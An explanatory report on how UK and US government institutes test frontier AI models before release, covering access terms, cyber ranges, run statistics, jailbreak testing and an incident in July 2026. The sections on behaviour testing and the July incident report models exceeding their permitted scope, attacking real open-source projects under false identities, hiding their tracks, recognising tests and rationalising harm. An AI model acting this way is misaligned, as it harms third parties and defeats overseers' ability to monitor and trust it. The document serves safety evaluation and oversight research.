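Developers keep changing a model until release, and often afterwards. In November 2025 AISI reported on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a copy saved during development. If a company trains a model further after saving a copy for testing, the results may no longer describe the model people use. Testing a copy from just before release avoids this problem but leaves little time to fix serious flaws.

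Repeated access is best because testers can then check each repair, as AISI did with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. But NIST's two announcements and the announcement of AISI's partnership with Microsoft set no minimum period for testing, so access "prior to" release could mean two months before or two days before. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI in 2026, it promised access later, but eWeek pointed out that AISI would miss the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

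### Publication, trade secrets and delay

The institutes have been able to publish at least some of their results, including some unfavourable to the companies. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and AISI announced the findings on 18 December, 13 days after the launch. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarised them and linked to a longer technical report. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the victim obtains from someone else) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The announced terms do not settle whether a developer may read a report before publication, ask for cuts or veto it.

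In the US, the known restriction on publishing came from the government. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo added that CAISI would probably keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The pause was not total, since AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of a Chinese model in July. Still, an agreement that lets an institute publish is of little use to outsiders if officials can block publication.

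Companies want protection for what they share. The June order lists such protections most clearly, making access to models subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and disclosure, and to precautions against untrustworthy staff. The announced terms of the UK and US institutes' own agreements contain no comparable list. Security is a practical concern as well as a commercial one. In 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By October the institute had changed the security of its evaluations, but more work remained.

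No announced term lets either institute delay a release. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that learns of a flaw may repair the model, postpone the launch or release it unchanged. A company still has reasons to act on a warning, because it will probably want the testers' help again and would look bad if it ignored the warning and an attack followed. These pressures work best when the flaw is easy to fix. OpenAI fixed the security holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but a flaw that took three months to fix would be a much harder test of the voluntary approach.

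### The White House framework for hacking tests

Since August 2026 the United States has also had a voluntary scheme for models that might be good at hacking. On 2 June, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design it. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, had only a consultative role. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished by the deadline.

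The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, using a classified process for measuring hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. These partners use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before its public release. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government may have access well over a month before the public does. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

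The order sets no penalty for a worrying test result, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Its practical provisions are mostly about defence. They set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and they help rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies obtain security tools. The tests are therefore better understood as a way to give defenders a head start than as a check on whether a model is fit for release.

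*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates considerable institutional machinery. It describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Companies that sell to the government or depend on its goodwill might find it awkward to decline to take part.

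The exact rules are hard to describe because the White House has kept them private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies. The details were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it in early August, so Axios found companies relying essentially on memory.

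People who attended the briefings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. One person described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified measurements may fill that gap for the NSA, but they don't help a company decide whether to submit a model. During the review, the government is to store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. In September, industry sources were still asking how to approach the government and who would review their models.

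The framework overlaps considerably with CAISI's work. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing. CAISI's agreements are broader because they also cover risks such as biological and chemical weapons. If a developer has signed one, two sets of officials could therefore test the same model for hacking.

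There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model on them and a hostile state could learn what American agencies worry about. These reasons do not explain why the procedure must also be secret. Nolan reported critics' fears that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start in AI. Many companies with less advanced models seem likely to be left out altogether. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the White House also did not explain at first how it would measure hacking ability or report results.

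### What the institutes can test without permission

An institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download the trained parameters and run them on its own machines. It doesn't have to reveal its questions to the developer, which helps when those questions draw on secret knowledge. It can also retrain the model to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models. Developers can try to make these models safe by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI found this method effective, but further training could sometimes undo its effect.

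CAISI and AISI have used this freedom mainly on Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. In July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Neither institute needed the developer's cooperation. AISI had earlier found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

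These figures give a rough idea of what a government gains from an agreement. A government with no agreements could learn about frontier hacking ability from open-weight models, but about half a year late. The delay would be longer when compared with a government that tests closed models before release. It would also learn much less about the safeguards on the leading closed products, because those safeguards depend on filters and monitoring that the companies run themselves.

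Another drawback of testing without permission is that it can only start after the developer has published the model and can no longer recall the copies. Early testing is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models. However, the White House framework excludes these models and, according to Axios, specifies that nothing in it should restrict them after release. CAISI can still arrange early access to an open-weight model if the developer is willing.

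Closed models fall between these cases. Once a company sells access to a model, an institute could buy an account like any other customer, but the company might block the account if the testers started asking about nerve agents. OpenAI had to turn off its ban system for AISI for this reason. If a company restricts a model to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, a foreign institute cannot even buy an account without the company's consent.

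## How do government scientists test a model before its release?

Pre-deployment tests usually follow the same order. The institute and the developer agree on the scope, the developer provides the model, and the scientists choose or build tasks. The scientists then try to get the model's best performance, run the model many times, score the runs, report to the developer and publish what they can. AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is a good example because the public record covers most of these steps. It tested capability, meaning what a model can do when asked. Tests of behaviour and safeguards need somewhat different methods.

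The British and American institutes developed some of this practice together. In April 2024, according to UK AISI, they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn and published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the launch. Their joint results on OpenAI's o1 followed in December. A common technique then was to give a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which is quick but reveals little about whether the model could finish a long, complicated job. By 2026 AISI was letting models work on a simulated computer network for a day or more.

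### Agreeing the scope and receiving the model

The developer and the government scientists first have to agree on which risks to test, which version of the model to use, which safeguards to switch off and how long the testers will have. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking risks from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI launched the model around the middle of the month, probably within a week of the last test.

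That left little time to retrain the model if the results were bad, but they could still inform other decisions, such as how tightly to restrict it. AISI said its results supported rating both GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber risk.

Four days is also a short time for the testers. AISI ran the model 12 times, and half of the runs took longer than 15 hours. Running them one after another would have taken at least five days, so AISI must have run several copies of the simulated network at once. An institute too small to do this could have the right test and scientists and still be unable to finish before the launch.

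The scope also covers what the testers may see. For a separate test of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, OpenAI let AISI see the model's full chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers or acts. Ordinary customers usually get a summary at most. Finally, the testers have to decide what the model can access. Agents that AISI was testing had already acted against real people and organisations in 2026, and AISI ran all its November tests with the internet off.

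### Choosing and building the tasks

The simplest hacking tests are short exercises with a definite answer. AISI has a set of about 70, which it calls "narrow cyber tasks". The easiest suit someone with technical experience but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require deep expertise. The tasks cover skills such as finding weaknesses in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. In many, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which proves that it has succeeded.

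An attacker needs to combine such skills over many hours and recover from mistakes. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can do this. The best known is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI left a route through the network for a model to find. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

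In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete The Last Ones. Once models can finish a test, it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, so AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) introduced the hardest of these on 1 December.

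Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how the American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and the NCSC helped review its defences. The network has separate parts for corporate work, management and research. AISI protected it with measures a careful company would use, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

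The model starts with a computer that can reach the network, but it has no login details for the network. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network, and gives no further guidance. The model proves it has control by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

Most importantly, Zero Energy has no planted route. In The Last Ones, the designers knew that a solution existed because they had put it there. Planting a route makes a test easier to build and score, but a model could do well by recognising the kinds of weakness that designers like to plant. In Zero Energy, the model had to find weaknesses that AISI did not know about. The disadvantage is that if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or whether there was no way in.

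### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or only one attempt. A determined attacker would try to get around these limits, so an institute measuring how dangerous a model is has to remove as many of them as it can. This is called elicitation, and it is much of the skill in testing.

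AISI does much of this work with Inspect, its software framework for evaluations, which it made freely available in April 2024. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring. In a hacking test, Inspect gives the model a description of the situation, and the model replies with a command. Inspect runs the command inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), returns the result and prompts the model for its next command. This loop continues until the model succeeds or reaches a set limit. Inspect also records each step so that people can check the test later.

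Because these parts are separate, a tester can replace one model with another and change nothing else, so differences in the scores are more likely to come from the models. The separation also lets outsiders rerun published tests, and AISI has offered dozens of ready-made ones since November 2024. Testers still have to use judgement to choose the tasks and set the size of the budget.

The budget matters a great deal. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when AISI raises it. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, using the same Inspect set-up, and added earlier results from AISI's cyber tests. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of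 very hard academic questions, typically allow 64,000 tokens per attempt, but the researchers allowed 5 million. The limit for The Last Ones was 100 million.

They also used two other simple methods. One was compaction, in which Inspect replaced the earlier part of a long run's record with a summary the model had written, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The other was to let the models submit an answer, learn in some runs whether it was right, and try again.

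Larger token budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work. Extra tokens helped less on other tests, and what helped most varied by test. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

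McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. The results would indicate what attackers could achieve with little money or with ample funding. This is good advice, although it makes testing more expensive, and ministers would probably prefer a single number to a curve they have to interpret.

Zero Energy shows how misleading a low token limit could be. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. When AISI compared open and closed models on its narrow cyber tasks in summer 2026, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That limit is sensible for comparing many models on short tasks, but on Zero Energy the model would almost certainly have failed every run under it, and AISI might have concluded that the network was safe from the model.

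Nobody can prove they have found everything a model can do. AISI says better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the Zero Energy results. It describes the results as minimum capabilities, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

### Running the test many times

A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next because its output is partly random. One success proves that an attack is possible, but testers need repeated runs to estimate how often it works. The table gives the results from AISI's ranges. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported the figures for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The author calculated the intervals with the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method.

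| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not calculated |
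| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72 to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

The interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower limit is the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time. A model that succeeds with probability p on each run succeeds on all 12 with probability p¹², and setting this equal to 0.025 gives p of about 0.74. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score therefore does not establish that it always succeeds, but a model that failed as often as one time in three would be very unlikely to achieve it.

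The results for The Last Ones are much less certain. The later version of Mythos Preview solved twice as many runs as the earlier one, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap of three or more runs in either direction about 37% of the time (author's arithmetic, using Fisher's exact test). The later version may well be better, particularly as it was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, but ten runs of each aren't enough to say by how much.

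The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is far clearer, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and the Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Even so, the estimates depend on which runs are counted. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. AISI reasonably excluded that run, but counting it as a failure would have lowered the lower end of the model's interval from 72% to about 62%.

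More runs would help, as 60 successes in 100 would shrink the interval to roughly 50 to 70%. On Zero Energy, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A hundred runs of the newer model would cost about $17,000, which is little for a government body that spent five months building the range. Time is a bigger constraint, as the median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 with GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 AISI released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise enough.

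The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run, which newspapers put in their headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what the model usually does, although an attacker who can run many copies at once may care more about the fastest run.

### Scoring the runs

Programs can score most hacking tests by checking whether the model recovered the flag or the administrator's password data. On The Last Ones, AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which helps distinguish a model that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start. Written answers to medical or scientific questions are harder to score. AISI often has another language model grade them using detailed instructions, and human experts can check whether its marks agree with their own.

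A score also may not show how a model got its result. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to examine the transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did). Transcripts can run to millions of words, and AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help people find the parts that deserve attention.

On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It suggests that the models were doing original security research rather than working through a list of familiar attacks, which is a more important finding than the time they took.

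### What the Zero Energy result means

AISI had intended the models to start the test outside the company's protected systems, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach internal services from the start, though without login details. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", because it resembles an attack by someone who already has some access to the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

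Zero Energy also had no security team. Its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. A real team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and almost two days to notice one by GPT-6 Astra. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

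Some technical choices made the attack easier, too. AISI turned off Windows protections that help isolate login secrets from the rest of the system, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra also attempted things that the public version should refuse to do.

Other features are harder to weigh. The network was small and entirely on company premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. It also had no real employees or old systems. Attackers often exploit old systems and careless employees, so their absence probably made Zero Energy harder to attack than many real networks, and Haigh said it may be more secure than many of them. The goal was also narrow, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

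The test's caveats matter more for well-defended organisations than for ordinary ones. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But judging by the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought some British companies' networks could fall to the newest models working without human help, and he called this "perhaps likely". That seems a fair reading, since the lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance for a company with no one watching its network at night.

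### Reporting and publishing the results

The developer hears about problems first, while it can still act on them. During its 2025 work on safeguards, AISI sent OpenAI reports as it went instead of waiting to write one final report. A capability test gives the developer less to repair, since the skill that lets a model attack a network also lets it find weaknesses for a defender. The developer can respond by strengthening safeguards or limiting who may use the model.

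AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, 18 days after the last test and about two weeks after the launch. It released a summary and a technical report. In advice published alongside them, the NCSC told British organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, remove unnecessary internet connections, and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh acknowledged that most of the measures were familiar but said the urgency was new.

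Publishing after the launch protects the company's commercial plans and gives it time to act on the findings, and the public still learns the result fairly soon. But customers who bought access in the first two weeks did so without AISI's evidence. The delay also means that outsiders usually see the final assessment and cannot tell which problems the developer fixed earlier. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years but has published detailed results for only some of them.

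### Testing how a model behaves

Capability tests don't show whether a model will use its abilities without being asked. This question became urgent in 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attacked real systems during safety tests. In September, AISI reported on whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar.

The test had to give the model a chance to misbehave without endangering anyone. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used language models to simulate the whole environment. When Astra issued a command, another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, replied with a plausible, invented result, and no computer ran the command. AISI ran the simulation with an adapted version of Petri, a testing tool that works with Inspect. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*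 (2026), AISI emphasises that the test caused no real-world harm.

In each scenario, Astra had a difficult hacking exercise to solve. Earlier attempts had failed, and the computer appeared to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. The instructions listed the parts of the network that Astra was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would still attack an open-source project (software that volunteers maintain in public) to reach its target through that software.

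A language model wrote 100 such scenarios, and AISI ran each one five times for up to 200 turns. Most began with a summary of previous work, like the ones Inspect creates by compaction, so the researchers could test Astra partway through a long and frustrating task without running the earlier part. Language models scored the runs using instructions that the researchers had refined and checked against their own judgement. The researchers then classified by hand how far the attacks had progressed.

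According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra also argued against accurate security reviews under false identities it had created. The percentages are probably too low for these scenarios, because some runs ran out of time while the model was still stuck at an earlier stage. GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the others, but AISI expected its result to be representative.

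One possible explanation is that Astra misunderstood the rules. The researchers checked this by adding a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. They used the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early testing. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and 4 of 49 with it. So unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, and developers can reduce the risk with little effort by writing better ones. But 8% is still a high rate for a plain violation of the rules, even in scenarios that AISI had picked because they caused trouble.

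In its written reasoning, Astra often discussed whether a target was in scope, and it sometimes attacked after concluding that the target was not. This also suggests that it did not simply misunderstand the scope. It justified such attacks by saying, for example, that they were harmless, that nothing explicitly prohibited them or that no other route remained.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement, which is Inspect's standard message to an agent working alone. In 44% of runs, it treated this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A clear refusal might have stopped Astra in many of these cases, but AISI's main results don't show whether it would have. The standard reply is realistic, though, because people often leave agents to work unattended.

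The method's main weakness is that Astra sometimes noticed signs of a simulation, such as mistakes in the results that Opus 5 invented. Opus 5 could go back and correct an error, but it did not catch them all. AISI thinks noticing these signs may have caused some of the misbehaviour. AISI still found the results concerning, partly because models had done similar things to real targets.

The rates also do not predict what ordinary users will experience, because AISI had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking. Those filters would probably have stopped much of the activity. The test measures how the model tends to behave without them, which matters if a filter fails. AISI concluded that developers may also need to confine and monitor their models, and warned that both defences could become less reliable as models improve.

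A behaviour test like this depends on knowing what to look for. AISI designed this one after real incidents had shown that models could attack software projects. It says that detecting kinds of failure not seen in any earlier model is "an urgent and open technical question".

### Testing safeguards and repairing them

Developers often report how well their safeguards work as a refusal rate. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is of limited use to a government, because a patient attacker can make many attempts and needs only one that works.

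AISI therefore also measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat, by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its first trends report, in December 2025, described one case in which that time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI still defeated the safeguards. But safeguards that take a specialist a working day to defeat will stop many less skilled people, and they give the company more time to notice those who are trying and close their accounts.

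An estimate of the effort needed to get past safeguards is also easier to use in a decision. In May 2025 AISI published an example of a safety case for safeguards, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The example uses the testers' estimate of that effort to model how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter. A developer can then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The estimate will be rough for real attackers, because AISI's testers are more skilled than most of them and have information from inside the company.

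The human effort needed to break a safeguard can also fall suddenly. In February 2026 AISI presented an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. Once a method like this exists, an attacker may need mainly computing time to break a safeguard that used to take an expert many hours. Measurements of effort are therefore valid only for the tools available at the time of the test, and institutes have to repeat them.

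The testing is meant to get weaknesses fixed, and in 2025 both institutes had some success. OpenAI fixed weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in response to findings from both. Anthropic went further in one case, restructuring its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness after government testers found a universal jailbreak that its filters failed to detect. Blocking only that jailbreak would have been faster, but the testers could probably have found a variation of it.

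These accounts come largely from the companies, which have good reason to publicise problems they have solved. But AISI was able to check OpenAI's fixes itself when it retested ChatGPT Agent.

A repair can also disappear when a company trains its next model. OpenAI now uses regression tests, which repeat attacks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. It reports that GPT-6 Astra withstands jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training methods, and its evidence for the improvement includes internal and external jailbreak testing. This doesn't show how much the government institutes' findings contributed.

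## How far can the test results be trusted?

A test can miss a real danger, or find one that would rarely arise in ordinary use. Testers may fail to get a model to show its full ability, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and the test may be too short or too unlike real life. AISI also learned in July 2026 that a test can put outsiders at risk.

### Why a low score is only a minimum

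Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Test results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long task. The trade association techUK notes in its summary of AISI's first trends report that better tools and scaffolding consistently raised models' scores on cyber tests. A low score may therefore reflect poor scaffolding, or a token budget that ran out just before the model would have broken into the target system.

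Testers can also set a task badly. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that faulty instructions in some of the institute's July 2026 tests led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its permitted scope. An agent that gave up at that point would have looked incapable. AISI has promised extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

Better tools and instructions may not help if a model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten ways to detect sandbagging in an auditing game, an exercise in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. AISI has also published a protocol for elicitation experiments and offered outsiders a bounty for better scaffolding.

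One genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails a hundred times might still succeed with a different tool or a larger budget. Low scores also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, according to techUK, frontier models still struggled with realistic, multi-stage cyber challenges. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed one such challenge, The Last Ones.

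### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model can find clues in an artificial-looking task or on the computer it is using. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

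A model may recognise a test without saying so in its text. Anthropic reported its own tests of Mythos Preview in a technical document called a system card. Failure First compiled figures from the card that put "unverbalized" evaluation awareness at about 29%. Testers who relied only on the model's text would have missed this awareness.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort a result considerably. Suppose a model recognises 29% of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If testers see misbehaviour in 5% of all runs, the rate in ordinary use would be about 7% (5 divided by 0.71). If the model recognised 90% of its tests, the same 5% would imply a rate of 50%. This illustration is the author's own and assumes that the model never suspects a test in ordinary use.

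Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may treat its victims as fictional. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project during AISI's July tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated those tests in simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

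The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI called this "motivated reasoning" because the errors favoured continuing with the task.

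One objection to this experiment is that the targets in the recreated tests were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even if its reasons were poor. But in July similar reasoning accompanied an attack on real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a victim suffers the same harm whatever the model concluded.

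Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own analysis by replaying the July transcript from a chosen point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Each replay started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% is not a general attack rate.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from better training, but it may not if the newer models recognised the test.

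Testers try to settle such questions by reading a model's chain of thought, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that false justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "this person is simulated" may judge a harmful action to be harmless. The researchers found these problems most prominently in Mythos 5, but they also found similar ones in other companies' models.

### Short tests and incomplete simulations

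Some faults appear only after long use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that long runs on connected systems were difficult to test in a short period. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy lasts longer than 24 hours.

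AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the White House framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Both periods are longer than Anthropic's review but short compared with the months a model spends in use.

The Institute for Security and Technology instead wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use and renew permission repeatedly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar system, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. This gives slow-developing faults more chances to appear, although the company still makes the decisions.

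Even a long test leaves out parts of the real world. Zero Energy was easier to attack because it had no security team, but tests that leave out persistent users can make safeguards look stronger than they are. In November 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice. A model may refuse a dangerous request but help after the user rephrases it several times or gradually changes the context, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains. Testers can check for this with long conversations, but these take more time to run and score.

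### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI gave its agents internet access partly because real attackers have it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, one existing and one new. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI.

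In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to other people, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

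On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorised actions had begun as early as 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor to watch this test while it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

AISI's decisions contributed to the incident. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The legal news service Out-Law points out that AISI had also never told the agents what they must not do online. The faulty instructions made the task seem impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to use extreme methods. AISI says the instructions do not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had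 everything they needed to solve the task properly.

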